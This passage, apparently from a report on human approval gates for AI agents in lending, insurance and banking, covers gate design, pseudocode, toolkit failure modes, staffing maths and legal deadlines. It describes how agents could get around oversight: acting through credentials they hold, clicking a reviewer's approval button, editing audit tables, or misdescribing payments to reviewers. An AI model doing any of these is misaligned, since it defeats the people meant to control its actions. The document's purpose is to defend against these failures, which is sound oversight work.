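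Part of the cause is that escalation in many firms is only "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record, according to the SAFR white paper as quoted by Boksic. Every paused case should therefore have a deadline and a second reviewer who takes over before the deadline passes. The queue should put urgent patients first, even if the agent ranks them differently.

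The insurer also has to decide beforehand what happens if both reviewers miss the deadline. The agent must not deny a request because time ran out, since by law only a professional can make that decision. The insurer could let the agent approve low-risk requests, such as six sessions of therapy, and would then save nothing by delaying them. Higher-risk requests, such as spinal surgery, should go to the medical director.

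A lender's AI agent can drive applicants away by repeatedly asking for documents. An applicant who has to send a third set of bank statements may give up, and the lender will record a withdrawal instead of a refusal. A person should review the file before the agent asks a second time. The lender should also report withdrawals and long-pending applications alongside refusals, because a low refusal rate may just mean that applicants are giving up.

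## Building the pause and the approval

An approval gate is software that stops an agent before an action and lets it proceed only after a human's approval is recorded. Several toolkits for building agents include a pause function, so a basic gate takes only a few lines of code. A gate that a lender or insurer can rely on takes more work, because it has to handle crashes, changed facts and reviewers who don't answer.

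### The sequence

For the $8,000 car loan, a complete gate works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as paying $8,000 into the applicant's account.
2. Software outside the model intercepts the proposal and looks up the rule for it.
3. The gate saves the proposed payment, the evidence and the agent's place in the workflow.
4. The gate sends the case to a reviewer with the right qualifications and authority.
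5. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the payment, or asks for more information.
6. After an approval, the gate checks that nothing important has changed and makes the payment once.
7. The gate logs each of these events as it happens.

Interception works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Before agents, the person who approved an action usually also held the login needed to carry it out, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guarded Commits*. Now the agent's own process may hold that login while a person reviews the case on another screen, so the agent can act without waiting for approval. The lender should therefore give the payment login only to the gate. An instruction to "ask before paying" can't replace the gate, because a model can fail to follow it.

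A Microsoft reference design requires every agent to call a separate authorization service before it uses a tool. The service can allow the action, deny it, require approval or mask data, which is close to SAFR's four outcomes. The check also has to cover every agent in a chain. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that its toolkit runs input checks only on the first agent and output checks only on the agent that writes the final answer. Neither would cover a payment made by an agent in the middle, so OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

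The following pseudocode covers the whole sequence:

```
propose(action, evidence):
    rule = look up the rule for this action
    if rule says "refuse": log it and stop
    if rule says "allow":  run it once, log it and stop
    request = save(action, evidence, rules version,
                   fingerprint of all three,
                   expiry time, status "waiting")
    log("proposed", request)
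    send request to a reviewer with the required license or role
    pause this branch of the workflow

decide(request, answer, login):
    reviewer = check identity and license from the login
    stop unless status is "waiting" and request has not expired
    log("decided", request, reviewer, answer)
    approve: set status to "approved", then commit(request)
    edit:    close request, then propose(edited action, evidence)
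    reject:  close request and give the agent the reason
    ask:     close request, get the information, then propose again

commit(request):
    if the fingerprint no longer matches, or a key fact has changed:
        return the case to the reviewer and stop
    change status from "approved" to "running" in one database step
    result = run(saved action, key = request ID)
    log("done", request, result)

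on_expiry(request):
    log("overdue", request)
    open a new request for the backup reviewer
    # silence never counts as "reject"
```

An edited action goes back to the start because a different rule may apply after the edit. For example, a loan officer who raises a payment from $8,000 to $80,000 might need a manager's approval.

### How three toolkits pause and resume

LangGraph is a toolkit from the company LangChain for building workflows out of steps called nodes. When a node calls the function `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves the workflow's state and waits indefinitely for the firm's application to send an answer. It then reruns the whole node from the beginning, so if the node emailed the surgeon's office before the pause, the office gets a second email. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

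OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that a developer using the Agents SDK can set `needs_approval` on the payment tool, either for every call or through a function that decides case by case. When a call needs approval, the run stops and returns the pending calls, along with a state that the application can keep in a database. Each approval normally covers one specific call, but the option `always_approve` also lets future calls through, so a lender should disable it for payments. OpenAI also suggests storing a version marker with the saved state, because the model, instructions or tools may change while a call awaits approval.

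Temporal is a workflow engine that runs long processes and restores them after a crash. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the workflow receives the reviewer's decision as a message called a Signal and accepts it only if its request ID matches that of the pending request. A timer limits the wait for a decision and keeps running through restarts.

An insurer whose cases wait for days will probably want a workflow engine or something similar, because LangGraph's pause has no built-in deadline. The insurer can still build the agent with LangGraph or OpenAI's toolkit.

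The toolkits can also fail in ways that a quick demonstration won't reveal. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an add-on that pauses a tool only when a condition is true, and checks the condition again on resuming. Suppose a lender pauses payments once the day's total passes $500,000. An officer rejects a paused payment the next morning, after the total has reset to zero. The condition is now false, so the software ignores the rejection and makes the payment. The condition should depend only on facts that can't change during the wait, such as the amount of this loan.

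The same add-on offers four answers: approve, edit, reject and respond. "Respond" is for answering questions that the agent asks a person, and the model treats the reply as a successful result. If an officer uses it to write "don't pay this", the agent may tell the applicant that the money is on its way, so a payment screen shouldn't offer "respond".

### Tying the approval to the exact action

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by attaching the approval to a hash, a short code that is calculated from the content and changes if the content does. They also tie the approval to specific evidence and a specific version of the firm's rules. If the agent changes the receiving account after the loan officer approves, the hash no longer matches and the gate blocks the payment.

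European payment law already works this way for customers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code that authorizes an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. For a batch of payments, it must match the total and the named payees. Any change to these details invalidates the code, and the payment provider may accept it only once. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering. These rules are a good model for a loan officer's internal approval, though they don't govern it.

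The evidence for the full guarded-commit design is still limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed its records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but didn't run it in a working approval system. They also note that a valid record doesn't show that the reviewer was right. If the loan officer approves a payment based on a misread payslip, the gate will still let the payment through.

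### Rechecking facts and setting an expiry

A gate should run exactly the action the reviewer approved. *Agent-First Tool API*, a 2026 paper on tools for business agents, therefore has the system save the action's details and restore them after approval, so they can't change in the meantime. But the facts behind the action can still go out of date. LangChain advises developers to reread outside facts, such as prices and policies, after a long wait.

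The firm should decide beforehand which facts to recheck. Before paying out the loan, the gate might check that the applicant hasn't withdrawn, that the account is still open and that no other payment has gone out for the same loan. Before sending a denial, it should check for clinical records that arrived after the physician's review. If the missing therapy notes came in an hour ago, the case must go back to the physician with the new pages marked, but a corrected phone number doesn't justify another review.

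To avoid relying on an old approval, the lender needs one time limit for answering a request and another for using the approval. For example, an officer might have a day to answer and the lender four hours to use the approval. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, supports an expiry time on each request and treats a late answer as an error. The reviewer should see that error, or they may think they have settled a case that is still open.

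### When nobody answers

OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed" if a review times out, meaning that the action stays blocked. Some sample code wrongly treats a blocked action the same as a denial.

*Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide by Phillip published by Temporal, describes a workflow that gives the approver 48 hours to respond and sends a reminder during that time. The workflow then gives a backup approver another 48 hours. If neither responds, it rejects the document and notifies the submitter. Phillip suggests using the same design for loan applications and insurance claims. Automatically rejecting an expense report is only an inconvenience, but an insurer in California that copied this default could send out a medical denial that no licensed professional had made.

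The gate therefore needs an "overdue" status, separate from "rejected", that passes the case to the backup reviewer.

Missing a deadline also has legal consequences. In Medicare Advantage, a patient can appeal a plan's failure to give timely notice as if it were a denial, under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces. In North Dakota, according to Becker's *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (2026), a plan has seven calendar days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, and the service is approved if the plan misses the deadline. Phillip's two 48-hour periods would take 96 hours, so an urgent request there would already be approved when the software rejected it. The timers therefore have to follow the law that applies to each patient.

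### Running the action once

Suppose the gate sends the $8,000 and crashes before it records the payment. When it restarts, it finds an approved request with no result and may pay again.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated instruction. The gate sends the same key with each attempt, because the payment system makes only one payment per key and would treat a new random key as a new payment. Phillip builds the key from the workflow's ID and the step, and Bindschaedler and colleagues derive it from the approval record.

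This protection works only if the payment system checks the keys. If it doesn't, the gate should search for the payment before trying again. If the search doesn't show whether the money went out, a person should check with the bank, since a late payment is easier to fix than a double one.

A reviewer's answers can also cause duplicate actions. In LangChain's add-on, if a reviewer sends several answers at once and one is invalid, the actions for the others can run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those requests again runs the actions twice. LangChain recommends checking all the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time. The pseudocode adds another safeguard by letting only one process make the change from "approved" to "running".

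### Proving who approved

Sample code often doesn't verify the reviewer's identity. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the approve button sends the fixed text "admin", and the software records it as the approver. Phillip's workflow accepts whatever email address comes with the decision and doesn't check that it belongs to the assigned approver. These are reasonable shortcuts in a tutorial, but in a real system anyone able to send the approval message could approve under someone else's name.

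The gate should identify the reviewer by their login. For large payments and medical denials, it could also require a second proof of identity at the moment of decision, such as a security key. European payment law requires two elements from different categories: something the customer knows, has or is. Reviewers mustn't share logins, and the agent mustn't have access to a reviewer's browser, because it could then click the approval button itself.

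A login proves who the physician is, but not that their license is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues would accept a current proof of the reviewer's credentials, a time-limited proof that hasn't expired, or a fresh check that the credentials haven't been revoked. They apply this test when a firm wants to reuse an old approval, but it suits new decisions as well. The insurer could check the state medical board's records daily and confirm the stored result when the physician decides, so that someone whose license lapsed on Friday can't deny operations on Monday.

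The gate also has to match the reviewer to the case. A licensed eye doctor may know little about spinal surgery, so the insurer should record each reviewer's specialties and route requests accordingly.

### What the reviewer's screen must show

The screen largely determines whether a reviewer can meet the information part of the five-part test. For the spinal operation, it should show:

- *The source records.* The physician sees the scanned fax itself, not just the agent's summary, and a list of any pages the software couldn't read.
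- *The AI's reasons.* Each finding links to the page it came from, and "not found" looks different from "not met".
- *Contrary evidence.* The screen shows anything that points the other way, such as bills for six weeks of therapy visits.
- *The exact action.* The physician can read the whole letter and see who will receive it.
- *Equally easy answers.* Approving and denying the operation take the same number of clicks, and neither is selected in advance.

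The contrary evidence is the hardest part to supply. An agent that missed the therapy notes is unlikely to list them as evidence against its own conclusion. A separate search for reasons to approve the operation should cover sources the agent may not have considered, such as billing records.

The gate should fill in the amount, recipient and letter from the saved action. If the agent writes the description, it may describe a payment to the applicant when the action names someone else's account. Cloudflare recommends showing users every detail of the action, but its sample screen has only an amount, a description and the requester's name. A loan officer would not be able to spot a changed account from those details.

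If the agent proposes a denial, a button marked "approve" could mean approving the denial or the operation. "Cover the operation" and "deny coverage" are much clearer. Rejecting the AI's recommendation shouldn't require a long explanation if accepting it requires none. The insurer can ask for a short reason in both cases. A third button should let the physician ask for more information.

### Asking for the reviewer's view first

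A physician who sees "deny" before opening the file may look mainly for reasons to deny. The screen can reduce this risk by hiding the recommendation until the physician records their own view. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step didn't slow them down.

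So asking first makes reviewers more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It is still worthwhile for medical denials, since some states require an independent judgment anyway. It helps much less with the loan payment, where the officer mostly checks facts such as the amount and the account.

Simply withholding the AI's answer in some cases is riskier. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians. Withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a real problem. Clinicians may have read a missing prediction as reassurance. An insurer that hides the recommendation should therefore say that one exists and show it afterwards.

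The physician's first view should be short, such as "criteria met", "not met" or "can't tell", with a page reference. It should stay hidden from the model until the model has saved its recommendation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that what clinicians tell an AI system can lead it to accurate or harmful recommendations. An AI that has seen the physician's view may repeat it, and the physician could mistake this for independent confirmation.

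### The log entry

AG-UI's audit trail has three parts: what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what actually happened. An insurer also needs to record what the physician saw and whether they were qualified to decide. In this sample entry, the physician reads the faxed therapy notes that the agent couldn't:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request | CR-20881, spinal operation, California |
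| Agent and rules | Coverage agent 4.2; medical criteria version 12 |
| Agent's recommendation | Deny; six weeks of physical therapy not found |
| Evidence | 31 pages, fingerprint 9f3c…e1; software couldn't read pages 22–27 |
| Reviewer | Dr. M. Ortiz, spinal surgery |
| Identity and license | Password and security key; California license active at 10:02 |
| Pages opened | 1–8 and 22–27, from 10:02 |
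| First view | 10:09, criteria met |
| Recommendation shown | 10:10 |
| Decision | 10:11, cover the operation |
| Reason | Pages 22–27 show six weeks of completed therapy |
| Action | Approval notice sent once at 10:11, key CR-20881-1 |
| Result | Surgeon's office received the notice at 10:12 |

The gate should save the decision before the action runs, and block the action if the save fails. Phillip's workflow similarly gives priority to the audit record, making up to ten attempts to write an entry, compared with five to send a notification. The result needs a separate entry afterwards, because an approved action can still fail.

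The agent shouldn't be able to change the log. Nothing in Cloudflare's sample code stops a program with database access from editing the audit table, although Cloudflare calls the table "immutable". The insurer should send entries to a separate system that the agent can't write to. That system can store links and fingerprints instead of copies of the medical records, if the insurer keeps the original pages for as long as it keeps the log.

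## Calculating staff, delay and missed deadlines

A checkpoint can pass an overdue case to a backup reviewer, but that doesn't help if the backup's queue is also full. An insurer or lender can work out beforehand how many reviewers a checkpoint needs and roughly how long cases will wait. Sometimes the result rules out prior approval because the deadline is too short for anyone to read the case.

### How many reviewers a checkpoint needs

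The basic formula is:

*reviewers = cases needing review × minutes per review ÷ usable minutes per reviewer*

Suppose the health insurer receives 2,000 coverage requests a day. The agent approves 1,600 of them and sends the other 400 to clinicians, who need 12 minutes for each. That makes 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours, of clinicians' work a day.

On an eight-hour shift, a reviewer might have 6.5 hours for cases after breaks, meetings and training. Planning to fill only 85% of that time leaves slack for busy mornings and difficult files. Each reviewer then has about 332 usable minutes, so the insurer needs 14.5 reviewers, or 15 in practice. If clinicians had to review all 2,000 requests, the insurer would need 73 reviewers.

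The insurer needs more than 15 reviewers because some cases come back and some staff are away. If a fifth of the 400 cases return once with new records and each takes another 12 minutes, the insurer needs 18 reviewers at work each day. If 10% of staff are on holiday or ill on a typical day, it has to employ 20 people to have 18 at work.

The least certain number is usually the minutes per review. A firm should time real reviews, including the minutes spent opening records and writing the reason, because a small error can change the number of reviewers needed. If each review takes 15 minutes instead of 12, the firm needs 19 reviewers instead of the original 15.

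Virtually everyone in Medicare Advantage needs prior authorization for some services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Reviewing 53 million determinations at 12 minutes each would keep more than 8,000 clinicians busy all year.

### What happens with five reviewers

If the insurer has only five reviewers, each gets 80 cases a day. Even with no slack, that leaves under five minutes per case. In the sample log entry, Dr. Ortiz took nine minutes to read the relevant pages and approve the operation. The therapy notes began on page 22, and a physician with five minutes might well not have reached them.

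If the five reviewers insisted on taking 12 minutes per case, they would finish about 162 cases a day, and the backlog would grow by about 238 a day. By the end of the fourth day, about 950 cases would be waiting, or almost six working days of work, and a new request would be on course to miss a seven-day deadline.

The reviewers would more likely speed up. The insurer would meet its deadlines and its reports would show nothing wrong, even though the reviewers no longer had time to examine the evidence. (The lawsuits against Cigna concern far shorter reviews.) A manager who tracks only late cases will therefore unknowingly push reviewers to do worse reviews.

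### Why waits rise steeply near full use

Leaving 15% of a physician's time unfilled gives them room to catch up when cases arrive in bunches. A reviewer who has nothing to do at 10 a.m. can't save that time for the afternoon, so after a busy hour the queue shrinks only as fast as the spare capacity allows. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has a fifth of the day to catch up, while one who is busy 95% of the time has a twentieth.

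For a single reviewer, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

*average wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)*

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute reviews, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 85% | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |

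The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary a lot. If both were more regular, waits would be shorter, but they would still rise sharply when reviewers were busy nearly 100% of the time.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because a new case goes to whoever is free first. The equivalent formula for teams, Erlang C, was developed for telephone exchanges. With 15 reviewers and 400 cases a day, the average wait is under two minutes. With 14 reviewers it is about four minutes, and with 13 it is about 14 minutes. Twelve reviewers can finish only 390 cases a day even if they never pause, so the backlog grows by ten cases a day.

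An insurer with 13 reviewers would therefore look efficient until one fell ill. The short waits also depend on every reviewer being able to take every case. If only one physician on the team is qualified to judge spinal surgery cases, those patients face the waits in the table even when the other reviewers are idle.

### Several gates in one workflow

Each approval gate adds its own wait. A lender might have officers check income mismatches, review refusals just below the cutoff and release large payments. If the average wait at each gate is two hours, an applicant who goes through all three waits six hours on average, close to a full working day, not including the time the reviews take.

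Delays also become harder to avoid. If each of the three gates handles 90% of its cases within two hours, and delays at one gate don't affect the others, only about 73% of the applicants who pass through all three are handled within two hours at every gate. A file that reaches the last gate just after the officers go home also has to wait until morning.

The lender can shorten the wait by running independent checks at the same time. One officer can confirm the receiving account while another checks the applicant's income, so the applicant waits only for the slower check. Sending a file back to the officer who has already read it also saves time, though the lender may want a second person to release the money as protection against fraud.

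### Prior authorization deadlines

Since January 1, 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and most Medicaid programs and plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). Drug requests have separate and often shorter limits. For example, Medicaid plans have 24 hours for covered outpatient drugs.

Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, like employer plans, have up to 15 days to decide standard requests and 72 hours to decide urgent ones. CMS and ONC's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Interoperability Standards* (2026), a proposed rule, would cut the 15 days to seven for marketplace plans from October 2027. Insurers would need no more reviewers on average, because the amount of work would be the same, but they would have less time to catch up after a busy week.

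Prior approval by a clinician fits these deadlines if the insurer has enough staff, because a twelve-minute review takes up little of the seven days. But much of that time may pass before a clinician can decide. At CCHP, a county health plan in California, the seven days for Medicaid patients start when the request arrives, even if information is missing. If the coverage agent takes three days to detect that a fax is unreadable, and the surgeon's office takes four days to send a better copy, the physician has no time left. The agent should check for unreadable pages within minutes of receiving the request.

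Insurers need weekend staff for urgent requests. A request that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday is due by 5 p.m. on Monday. An insurer whose physicians work only on weekdays has one working day to decide it, or none if Monday is a holiday.

An insurer can't count on extending the deadline. In Medicare Advantage, the regulation reproduced by FindLaw allows up to 14 more days if the patient asks. The plan can also extend the deadline when this is in the patient's interest, either to get medical evidence from an out-of-network provider that might change a denial or because of "extraordinary, exigent, or other non-routine circumstances". A routine shortage of reviewers would be unlikely to qualify. The plan must explain the delay to the patient in writing. A missed deadline counts as a denial, so understaffing can lead to a denial without any clinician reviewing the case.

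### Deadlines of a month or more

Banks have much longer to report suspicious activity. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report, or within 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. That is easily enough time for a person to approve each report. But if a violation needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing money laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately, so reviewers need a way to handle urgent cases first.

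A long deadline can also hide a shortage of staff. Suppose an agent drafts 40 reports each working day and investigators can review 38. The backlog grows by two a day, and if the investigators take the oldest reports first, more than a year and a half passes before one is late. By then nearly 800 are waiting, and hiring one more investigator won't clear the backlog quickly. The bank should track the age of the oldest case from the start.

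The start of the 30 days is less clear if an agent does the first analysis. BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock* explains that the period starts when the bank concludes that it knows of, or has reason to suspect, reportable activity. An automated alert that still needs research doesn't necessarily start it. But if the agent has gathered the evidence and written that the transfers look like money laundering, an examiner could argue that the bank had reason to suspect reportable activity from that day. A cautious bank would count from the agent's finding, even if no investigator opens the file for two weeks.

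For the car loan, Regulation B generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. In practice the lender has much less time, because a customer who needs a car will take a competitor's offer long before then. A loan officer can still take an hour to release the $8,000 without losing many borrowers.

### Payments and trades that can't wait

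The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires an instant payment in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order. If the sender's bank gets no confirmation in that time that the money has arrived, it must immediately return the money to the sender's account. Nobody can open a file, read it and decide in ten seconds, so extra staff wouldn't help a bank meet the deadline if a person had to approve each payment.

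According to the regulation's preamble, banks screened each instant payment against sanctions lists, and the software flagged a very high number of them. Most were false alarms, but staff couldn't check them in time, so the banks rejected the payments. The regulation now requires banks to check their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and bars them from repeating that check during each instant payment. Banks can still carry out money laundering checks.

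People can still act before the ten seconds begin. Before the customer authorizes a payment, the bank must check the recipient's name against the account and warn the customer if they don't match. The customer then decides whether to go ahead. A European lender can also have a loan officer approve a payout before it sends the payment order, so the hour the officer spends on the review doesn't count towards the ten seconds.

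Automated trading leaves even less time for human approval. Knight Capital's faulty system sent roughly 1,500 orders a second. A person who spent one second on each of its four million orders would have needed more than 1,100 hours. People can instead approve the algorithm and its limits beforehand, and stop it when something goes wrong. The FSB's June draft describes kill switches that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.

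Approving rules instead of individual transactions can also work for fraud detection. The same draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new scam patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The fraud team approves every rule before the bank uses it. An analyst can spend an hour on a rule that software then applies to millions of payments.

| Decision | Time allowed | Does prior approval fit? |
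|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report, US | 30 days, or up to 60 without a suspect | Yes, with a fast lane for urgent cases |
| Consumer loan, US | Generally 30 days from a completed application | Yes, though customers expect a faster answer |
| Standard prior authorization, marketplace and employer plans | 15 days | Yes, with enough staff |
| Standard prior authorization, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid | 7 calendar days | Yes, with enough staff |
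| Urgent prior authorization | 72 hours | Only with enough staff, including at weekends |
| Outpatient drugs, Medicaid | 24 hours | Only with staff available every day |
| Instant payment in euros | 10 seconds | Only before the bank receives the order |
| Automated stock order | A fraction of a second | No; people approve the limits and can stop the system |

### When AI makes the preparation faster

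When AI speeds up the other steps in a process, human approval can become the slowest one. The FSB describes a medium-sized commercial bank that uses generative AI to prepare preliminary credit proposals for small businesses. Preparation time fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. At a large insurer, underwriters used to take one business day to prepare a preliminary assessment for a simple case, and two or three for a complex one. AI now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds. The insurer receives about 4,000 of these requests a month.

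The 45 seconds is the time it takes to produce a draft, which the underwriters still have to review. The customer's wait also includes the queue and the review, and the FSB doesn't report how long those take.

Suppose a credit proposal once took eight hours to prepare and one hour to approve. Cutting preparation to 15 minutes reduces the total from nine hours to an hour and a quarter. Approval then makes up 80% of the total, up from 11%, and eliminating preparation entirely would save only another 15 minutes.

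The effect on throughput is more severe. With 5.5 usable hours each, two approvers can handle 11 proposals a day. That was enough when ten analysts each wrote one a day. If AI lets the analysts write 100 a day, the bank can still approve only 11 unless it hires more approvers or they spend less time on each proposal. Spending less time requires no extra money or permission, so that is usually what happens.

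AI speeds up drafting, but approvers may also need more time to review each proposal. The bank's system extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, and approvers rated more than 70% of its text as valuable reference material. If nearly a fifth of the figures in a proposal could be wrong, an approver has to check them against the accounts. A bank that plans its staffing on the old review time may hire too few people. It should time reviews of AI drafts separately before deciding how many proposals to accept.

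### What published data show about queues

US health insurers had to publish their first prior authorization figures under the new federal rule by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found a median response time of about a day for standard requests in all the markets it examined. For urgent requests, the median was about half a day in Medicare Advantage and about a day in Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans.

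These medians are far below the legal limits, but they don't measure how long human reviewers take. Wellpoint, an insurer, states beside its figures that "1 day" means up to 24 hours and includes approvals made in real time or close to it. If software approves most requests immediately, we can learn almost nothing from the median about the requests that wait for a physician. KFF notes that insurers don't have to report the range of response times or break them down by type of service.

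One plan's counts suggest that a median can obscure missed deadlines. Memorial Hermann's *Prior Authorization Metrics Report* lists 2,052 urgent requests in 2025, of which the plan approved 1,865 and denied 62 within 72 hours. The other 125, or about 6%, were apparently late, though some may have had extensions. A shortage of reviewers would probably show up first in late cases like these.

Delays can also build up after the review, as with the unsent decision letters in Medicare's WISeR pilot. An insurer that stops timing a case when the physician clicks "deny" would miss this kind of delay.

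Little public data seems to exist on approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention over successive cases, though complaints about it are common. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England that traditional controls are under strain as AI agents move into core processes. Firms that pay for reviewers have an interest in saying this, so measured review times would be more convincing.

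An insurer can get review times from its own approval system, which already records when each physician opened the file and when they decided. If reviews take 12 minutes in the morning and 4 minutes by late afternoon, either the easy cases arrive late in the day or the physicians are rushing. Assigning cases at random across the day for a week or two would show which explanation is right.

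## Reducing the number of reviews within the rules

An insurer or lender whose reviewers are rushing can hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. The law often allows sending fewer cases, as long as a person still makes every decision that legally requires one. The safest reviews to drop are those that rarely change the decision, such as a physician's check of a request that clearly meets the criteria. Most of the methods below have little good evidence behind them, but a large trial in breast cancer screening has tested one.

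### Automating only the approvals

The coverage agent can approve clear requests and send the rest to a clinician. Most coverage laws permit this because they restrict only denials and, in some states, delays and reductions.

In June 2025 AHIP, the trade association for US health insurers, announced that in 2027 participating insurers would give at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time when the request included all the necessary clinical documents. The insurers also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review requests refused for clinical reasons.

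The target is a share of approvals, not of all requests. An insurer that receives 2,000 complete electronic requests and approves 1,800 would have to approve 1,440 of those in real time, leaving up to 560 requests for its staff. Faxed requests don't count towards the target.

Automating approvals also reduces review time by less than it reduces the number of reviews, because the easy cases are automated first. Suppose a clinician needs three minutes for each of 1,600 clear requests and 12 minutes for each of the other 400. Automating the 1,600 clear requests removes 80% of the cases but only half of the review time.

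The main risk is that nobody notices a wrongful approval. Patients appeal denials, but they have no reason to appeal an approval, even for an operation they don't need. Surgeons' offices may also learn which phrases get a request approved. In lending, a wrongful approval can leave someone with a debt they can't repay. It can also break EU law, because the Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only if the assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. A firm that automates approvals should therefore have people check a random sample of them.

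### Setting a threshold

A firm can also reserve human review for large or risky cases. No general US rule requires a person to release a loan payment, so a lender can set its own cutoff. A review pays for itself if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost, which gives a simple formula:

*cutoff = cost of a review ÷ (chance of a wrong payment × chance that the reviewer catches it)*

Suppose a review costs $15, one payment in 500 is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The cutoff is then $12,500, and the lender could let its agent pay out the $8,000 for the car without review. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the cutoff falls to $2,500. The lender can't set a sensible cutoff until it has measured how often payments are wrong and how often reviewers catch the wrong ones.

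The formula accounts only for the lender's money. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose a car and the job they drive to. A lender that used this formula for refusals would review too few of them.

A further weakness of risk-based thresholds is that the software's own risk score determines which cases a person sees. If the software scores a dangerous case as safe, that case gets less attention than it needs.

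### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on risk thresholds comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Half the women had this double reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

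A radiologist still read every scan, and radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests. The AI system decided only whether a scan got a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of following the women for two years.

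| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | About 61,000 | About 110,000 |

Interval cancers appear after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Their rate is the most important result for anyone thinking of cutting reviews, because they include the cancers that the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, which could be due to chance. The study was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the data ruled out a larger increase at the usual confidence level.

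Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks on the scans and how much from choosing which scans to read twice. It also tested only one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

The trial supports reducing the number of readers from two to one, but not removing the only reader. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each scan, so a hospital there has no second reading to drop. An insurer that has two physicians review expensive cases could copy the design and have one physician review the low-risk ones. It couldn't cite the trial to justify letting software deny operations without a physician's review.

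Few firms could measure their mistakes as well as the Swedish researchers did. A missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, but a lender can't learn whether the applicants its agent rejects would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

### Approving the rule in place of each case

At one bank in the FSB's draft, staff approve fraud rules instead of individual payments. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Its agent has helped write or update three quarters of its card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier.

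The bank credits the agent with part of that fall, but fraud also changes for other reasons, and there was no comparison group. The figure also leaves out honest customers whose payments the rules blocked. At a bank that handles five million payments a day, a rule that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 would stop 5,000 legitimate payments daily. The person approving a rule should therefore see how it would have worked on past payments, including how many legitimate ones it would have blocked.

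The loan agent could use the same method. A loan officer could approve a rule instead of checking every payslip. The rule would multiply fortnightly pay by 26 and divide the result by 12 to get monthly income. This would correct the income of every applicant whose payslip the agent recognizes as fortnightly, including those who would never have complained.

Approving a rule doesn't replace making the individual decisions reserved for humans, though. For example, a physician who approves the criterion "six weeks of physical therapy" hasn't considered the patient whose therapy notes the agent couldn't read.

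### Checking a sample afterwards

Reviewing only a sample of cases is lawful wherever no rule requires a person to review each one. FINRA's supervision rule lets brokers select transactions for detailed review based on risk, and the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot rely partly on samples.

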